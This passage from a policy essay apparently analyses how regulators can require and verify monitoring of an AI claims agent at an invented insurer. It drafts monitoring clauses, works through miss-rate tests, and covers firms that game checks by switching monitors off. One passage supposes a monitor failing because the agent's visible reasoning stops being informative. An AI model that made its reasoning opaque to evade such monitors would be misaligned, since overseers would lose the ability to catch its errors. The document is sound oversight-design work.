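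Fixing the plan in advance takes much less work. Before each quarter, the insurer files its definition of harm, population, sample size, judge and method of calculation. It can change the plan for the following quarter if it explains why. This stops the insurer from picking the best of 20 results, but the insurer can still file a plan that favours it, so someone competent has to read the plan.

Random inspections prevent a company from planning around known dates. Suppose an insurer switches its monitor off on 10% of days to save money. Twelve inspections on random days have a 72% chance of finding the monitor off at least once, and 29 have a 95% chance. If the insurer knows the dates in advance, twelve inspections may never find it off. The inspections can be short, because the inspector only has to check that the monitor is running and copy the day's log.

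A regulator also needs evidence that doesn't come from the firm. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 publicly reported AI incidents and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 of them. Journalists, users, researchers and others found the rest. In 77.1% of the incidents, they saw no evidence of the kind of monitoring that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires. This doesn't establish that the firms had no monitoring, because they searched incident reports for keywords, and problems that firms catch early seldom become public. The study also reports far better compliance among internally detected incidents, but it counted the method of detection as evidence of monitoring, so its definitions account for part of the difference. Still, a rule that gives customers and employees a working way to report errors would cost little,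 and New York's misrouted calls show why the regulator should test the reporting channel.

Reporting several measures together makes gaming harder, because a trick that improves one often worsens another. If the insurer reports its miss rate alongside its false-alarm rate, uncaught errors and abandoned claims, the switch from refusals to requests for documents becomes visible. It is better to attach penalties only to the limits on misses and false alarms, and to use the other figures to decide whom to inspect. If every measure had a binding limit, a good monitor would too often fail one by chance, as it would with separate limits for many groups.

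Penalties have to be larger when detection is less likely. If skipping the reviews saves an insurer €300,000 a year and the regulator would notice 5% of the time, the fine has to exceed €6 million to make cheating unprofitable. In New York, a year of maximum daily fines for one violation comes to $547,500, but if the department notices only one problem in 17, the expected fine is about $32,000, even for an employer whose audit it has reviewed.

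A small firm can't pay a very large fine, a court may find it disproportionate, and it falls hardest on a firm that failed honestly and reported it. Timing also matters, since the banks that underreported their risk did so when they were short of capital. Raising the chance of detection is therefore usually more useful than raising the fine, and the largest fines should apply to concealment and false records.

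Burnat and Davidson (2026) reach a compatible result in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, using a mathematical model of an AI vendor and its customer. The vendor makes its system only as open to inspection as the customer requires, and reduces harm only as far as the expected penalties make worthwhile. In their worked example, the probability of harm is 37% when customers can't easily switch vendors and nobody has independent audit rights. Easier switching lowers it to 27%, and adding strong audit rights lowers it to zero. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the example supports the direction of the effects but not their size. The model also supports liability for the harm itself, because that doesn't depend on evidence the vendor controls. Such liability works for a customer who knows that a claim was wrongly refused, but much less well for people who never learn that an AI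 system harmed them.

Critics of performance-based rules can reply that almost every remedy here requires skills that few regulators have, such as writing realistic test cases, judging a sampling plan and noticing a flattering definition. New York's department missed most of the problems in 32 short documents, and New Zealand's certifiers approved walls that later rotted. If a regulator can't do this work, a prescriptive minimum may protect people better, because an inspector can verify it with a checklist. New Zealand moved in this direction when it revised its officially approved building methods to call for treated timber and, in riskier designs, a drained cavity behind the cladding.

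The objection is strong, but prescriptive rules don't make up for a weak regulator either. Local Law 144 prescribes the audit, the statistic and the notice, and it still failed to show whether hiring tools discriminate. A prescriptive minimum has to be simple enough for the regulator to enforce and apply to everyone it is meant to cover.

For the claims agent, the minimum could be a monthly review in which people who did not handle the original claims decide 100 randomly chosen refusals afresh. The insurer would file the results on a standard form. A clerk can check whether the form has arrived, and an inspector can ask for the 100 files. The reviews also provide the evidence needed for a statistical duty. If 15% of the refusals are wrong, six months of reviews will contain about 90 wrongful ones, enough to support a 10% limit if the monitor missed no more than four. A regulator could start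 with this requirement and add the limit once it has staff who can test the figures. It should make clear from the start that filing the form is no defence for an insurer that does nothing to correct the errors its reviews keep finding.

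## A draft monitoring clause worked through with numbers

A monthly review of 100 refusals can be the whole rule or the fixed minimum within a fuller rule. The three drafts below show the difference for the invented insurer, its claims agent and its monitor. The drafts and all their figures are illustrative.

In the EU, a clause like this would add to insurance law, since the AI Act's high-risk duties probably don't cover the claims agent. The 2025 *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* from EIOPA, which coordinates the EU's insurance supervisors, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that are neither banned nor high-risk. Under the Opinion, insurers should define the accuracy they expect and measure performance with metrics such as recall, which for a monitor is 100% minus the miss rate. The Opinion contains no figures and creates no new requirements, so a binding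 limit would have to come from a legislature or a regulator.

### Technique version (illustration)

1. The insurer shall run a second AI model, from a different supplier, over every refusal the claims agent proposes.
2. If the second model gives a refusal a score of 0.80 or more, a claims handler shall decide the claim before any letter goes out.
3. The insurer shall keep every score for two years.

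An inspector could check all of this in an afternoon. But an insurer could comply with a model that finds hardly any wrongful refusals.

### Statistical version (illustration)

1. *Misses.* Each quarter, the insurer shall put 600 wrongful refusals with known answers through its complete monitoring system. The upper 95% confidence bound on the miss rate shall be at most 5%, without rounding. People who neither build nor run the monitor shall choose the cases, and the insurer shall use each case only once.
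2. *False alarms.* Refusals that the monitor flags and a handler then upholds shall make up at most 10% of all refusals the agent proposes in the quarter.
3. *Recalibration.* The insurer shall recalibrate the monitor and repeat the test at least once every 12 months, before a new version of the agent or the monitor goes into use, and within 30 days after a new product, region or cause of loss reaches 10% of a month's claims.
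4. *Records.* For each proposed refusal, the insurer shall record the time, the versions of the agent and the monitor, the threshold, the score, the decision, the chance of selection for review, any later finding and the response, under one case number.
5. *Retention.* The insurer shall keep these records for 23 months, and for longer while anyone disputes them.
6. *Response.* A handler shall decide every flagged claim before a refusal goes out. After 21 to 30 misses in a test, the insurer shall repeat it within 30 days with 600 new cases. After 31 or more misses, or more than 20 in the repeat test, handlers shall approve every refusal until the insurer has corrected the monitor and it passes a new test.

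The definition of a wrongful refusal, the nine record fields and the 23 months follow from the reasoning given earlier for each. Checking the false-alarm limit requires no extra labelled cases, because handlers open every flagged file anyway. With 2,400 refusals a quarter, the insurer could have up to 240 false alarms, or 10% of all refusals. If 360 of the refusals were wrongful, those 240 would be about 12% of the justified ones, so the limit is slightly looser than it looks.

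Paragraph 3 covers new products because insurers extend systems that work. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, the company is exploring similar agents for travel delays, simple car claims and property damage.

### Mixed version (illustration)

The mixed version contains all six paragraphs of the statistical version and adds these:

7. Each month, handlers who did not decide the original claims shall decide a random 100 refusals afresh, and the insurer shall file the results on the regulator's form.
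8. If a week's claims reach twice the weekly average of the past year, the insurer shall complete an extra review of this kind within five working days.
9. The insurer shall send no refusals while its monitor is not running.
10. An insurer with fewer than 1,500 proposed refusals a quarter may have handlers decide all of them, in which case paragraphs 1 to 3, 7 and 8 do not apply. Alternatively, once it has passed a full test, it may test 150 new cases a quarter and count the misses in its latest 600.
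11. Compliance with paragraphs 7 to 9 is no defence to a breach of paragraphs 1 to 6.

### How many misses pass

The monitor can miss at most 20 of the 600 cases. The binomial bound is 4.8% for 20 misses and about 5.001% for 21. Paragraph 1 forbids rounding because an insurer could otherwise round to one decimal place and pass with 21 misses.

A drafter who wants a different test can use an approximation given in *Sample Size Determination Under Selection Bias* (2026). Adapted to a monitor, it gives the number of cases as

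n ≈ ¼ × x × (2 − p) / p + m/2,

where p is the limit on the miss rate, m is the number of misses the drafter wants to allow, and x is the 95% point of the chi-square distribution with 2(m + 1) degrees of freedom. In a spreadsheet, x is CHISQ.INV(0.95, 2*(m+1)). For a 5% limit, 20 misses need 577 cases and 21 need 601.

The next table shows how monitors of different quality would do in the illustrative test. The last column includes monitors that pass on the repeat.

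| True miss rate | Passes (up to 20 misses) | Repeats the test (21 to 30) | Fails outright (31 or more) | Passes in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98.9% | 1.1% | Under 0.001% | Over 99.9% |
| 3% | 73.3% | 26.4% | 0.3% | 93% |
| 5% | 3.2% | 51.6% | 45.2% | 4.8% |
| 7% | 0.008% | 2.8% | 97.2% | 0.008% |

Under a 5% limit, a firm needs a monitor with a true miss rate of about 2.4% to pass the first test in 95% of quarters. A monitor at 3% is well within the limit, but it would pass the first test in all four quarters of a year only 29% of the time. The repeat test makes the clause much less harsh and adds little risk for customers, since a monitor exactly at the limit still has less than a 5% chance of passing when both tests are counted.

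A supervisor should not treat a first failure as proof of a bad monitor. If 40 insurers had monitors with a true miss rate of 3%, about 11 would fail the first test each quarter, and about three would still not have passed after the repeat. A result of 31 or more misses is much stronger evidence of a bad monitor. These percentages apply only to harms that resemble the seeded cases.

A legislature could also fix the two risks in the table and leave the number of cases open. EU law does this for measuring instruments such as gas meters and taximeters. When an inspector tests a sample from a batch, the sampling plan must meet two conditions. One links a 95% chance of acceptance to batches with 1% defective instruments, and the other links a 5% chance to batches with 7%.

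Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021) showed in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1* that the wording of those conditions is ambiguous. Under a European guide, 95% is the maximum probability of accepting a good batch, so the plan has to reject good batches at least 5% of the time. Some plans that satisfy the guide require few instruments to be tested, allow no defects, and reject more than a third of batches in which only 1% of the instruments are defective. Klauenberg and colleagues would change the wording to "no less than 95%" and "no more than 5%". An inspector could then test 109 instruments from a very large batch and accept the batch if no more than three were defective.

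The equivalent for monitors might require a test that passes a monitor with a 2% miss rate at least 95% of the time and one with a 5% miss rate at most 5% of the time. A test of 410 cases that allows up to 13 misses would meet this requirement. The insurer would need 190 fewer cases a quarter, but a monitor with a 3% miss rate would pass only about 65% of the time instead of 73%. Klauenberg and colleagues also suggest varying the permitted risks with the damage an error can cause, which would suit a regulator covering both €50 and €5,000 claims.

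### The claims agent's model is replaced

The hours below are based on an assumed 15 minutes of work for each test case or review. Four quarterly tests take 600 hours a year. The mixed version's monthly reviews add 300 hours, which brings the total to about half a full-time post.

Suppose the supplier replaces the model behind the claims agent. Under the technique version, the insurer can remain compliant at no extra cost by keeping its second model running, but nobody has to check whether the second model can recognise the new agent's mistakes.

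The statistical version requires a new test before the change. The seeded cases should resemble refusals by the new agent, which may make different mistakes and explain them differently. The insurer could get them by running the new agent on old claims that it rightly paid. At the error rate in the invented month, about 46,000 such claims would produce 600 wrongful refusals. People would then check these refusals.

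The statistical version therefore still works when the supplier updates the model, but each update takes about 150 hours of testing. If the supplier changed the model every month, testing would take a full-time employee, and the insurer would probably skip some updates. The statistical version also depends on the supplier announcing updates. EIOPA considers insurers ultimately responsible for AI systems they buy and mentions contract clauses, external audits and testing as ways to deal with what suppliers won't disclose. The mixed version gives some protection against an unannounced change, because the monthly review would reveal a large rise in wrongful refusals.

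### The monitoring technique stops working

Suppose the second model relied on the claims agent's visible reasoning, and that reasoning has become so uninformative that the miss rate rises from 2% to 7%. The technique version still requires the second model, so the insurer has to keep paying for it until somebody amends the rule. If the insurer wants a monitor that works, it has to pay for that as well.

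Under the statistical version, the next quarterly test would almost certainly reveal the problem. With 360 wrongful refusals a quarter, a three-month delay would add about 18 misses. The insurer could then switch to another technique without asking anyone. Until the new monitor passed, handlers would have to approve about 800 refusals a month, which would take 200 hours.

That is expensive but feasible for simple claims. Allianz already sends potential rejections of its Australian food claims to experienced handlers. The mixed version costs more and adds little in this case, because a random sample of 100 refusals would contain about 15 wrongful ones, too few to show a rise in the miss rate from 2% to 7%.

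### Claims change after a storm

Small food claims surge after natural disasters. Before Allianz introduced its agents, it could take four days or more to process each claim because staff were concentrating on more complex ones. Suppose a storm raises the invented insurer's claims from 10,000 to 40,000 a month and proposed refusals from 800 to 3,200. Many weather stations have lost power, so 30% of these proposed refusals are wrongful instead of the usual 15%.

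If the second model reads the same incomplete weather data, it may miss most of these errors even though the insurer complies with the technique version. The statistical version isn't much better, because the monitor may have passed its last test on cases from ordinary weather, and the insurer could send thousands of letters during the 30 days allowed for recalibration.

Only the mixed version handles the surge well, because the surge triggers an extra review within five working days. If the insurer investigates whenever handlers find at least 23 wrongful refusals among the 100 files, it would have about a 95% chance of detecting this change and a 2% chance of a false alarm in a normal week. The insurer can also use the same files to check the monitor. If the monitor missed six of 30 wrongful refusals, a monitor with a 5% miss rate would do that badly only about one time in 300.

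The review takes 25 hours when handlers are busiest. If too few are available, the insurer can hold back refusals for a few days while the agent keeps paying valid claims. Some customers would wait longer for a justified refusal, but that does less harm than sending hundreds of wrongful ones.

### A small firm cannot afford 600 cases

Suppose a small insurer receives 2,000 claims a month and proposes 480 refusals a quarter, 72 of them wrongful. The version of the clause that requires a technique is by far the cheapest, because the insurer only has to license a second model and open the flagged files. Whether this spending benefits customers depends on the second model.

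The test in the statistical version would take the insurer 150 hours a quarter, which is longer than the 120 hours its handlers would need to decide all 480 refusals without the agent. Paragraph 10 of the mixed version therefore lets a small insurer use the agent to pay claims and leave refusals to people. If handling a test case takes as long as deciding a refusal, this option takes less time for any insurer with fewer than 600 refusals a quarter.

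An insurer with 1,200 refusals would need 300 hours to decide them all. It could instead use the other option in paragraph 10 and spend about 113 hours on 150 test cases and the monthly reviews, but it would detect a rise in the miss rate more slowly. If the rate rose from 2% to 6% in the latest quarter, the insurer could expect only about 18 misses in its latest 600 cases and would usually pass.

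A shorter test of 59 cases with no misses allowed would take only 15 hours, but a monitor with a 2% miss rate would fail it 70% of the time.

Recital 6 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the omnibus that amended the AI Act, recognises that smaller companies need proportionate rules and targeted support. In a monitoring rule, relief for small insurers should make the test less expensive without changing the permitted miss rate, because a wrongful refusal harms a customer just as much at a small insurer as at a large one. A regulator could let insurers that use the same monitor at the same threshold share one test, as long as each insurer separately checks that its own handlers receive and act on the alarms.

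### A checklist for an existing rule

1. Could an outsider show from the firm's records that the firm had broken the rule?
2. Does the rule define the harmful event and who decides whether it happened?
3. Does it limit both misses and false alarms, with a confidence level?
4. How often would a good monitor fail the test, and how often would a bad one pass?
5. Which changes require a new test, and how soon?
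6. Do the records include cases without an alarm, and does the firm have to keep them until somebody has checked the outcomes?
7. What must the firm do after an alarm, and after a failed test?
8. If the firm's monitoring technique stopped working, would the firm have to replace it?
9. Can the smallest firm under the rule afford to comply?

Article 72 of the EU AI Act does best on questions 8 and 9 because it requires monitoring that can show continuous compliance and is proportionate to the risk. On question 1, an outsider could prove that a provider had no plan, but would find it much harder to prove that its monitoring was weak. The text published by the AI Act Service Desk leaves questions 2 to 4 to the provider. On question 5, it requires monitoring throughout the system's lifetime but doesn't specify when to test again.

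For question 6, the duty to actively collect data supports a demand for records of unflagged cases, but the retention periods are in other articles. The European Union has also empowered its AI Office to order companies it supervises to keep the data needed to assess compliance, but this helps only if the order comes before the company deletes the data. On question 7, Article 72 requires the provider to evaluate what it finds, but other provisions cover correction.
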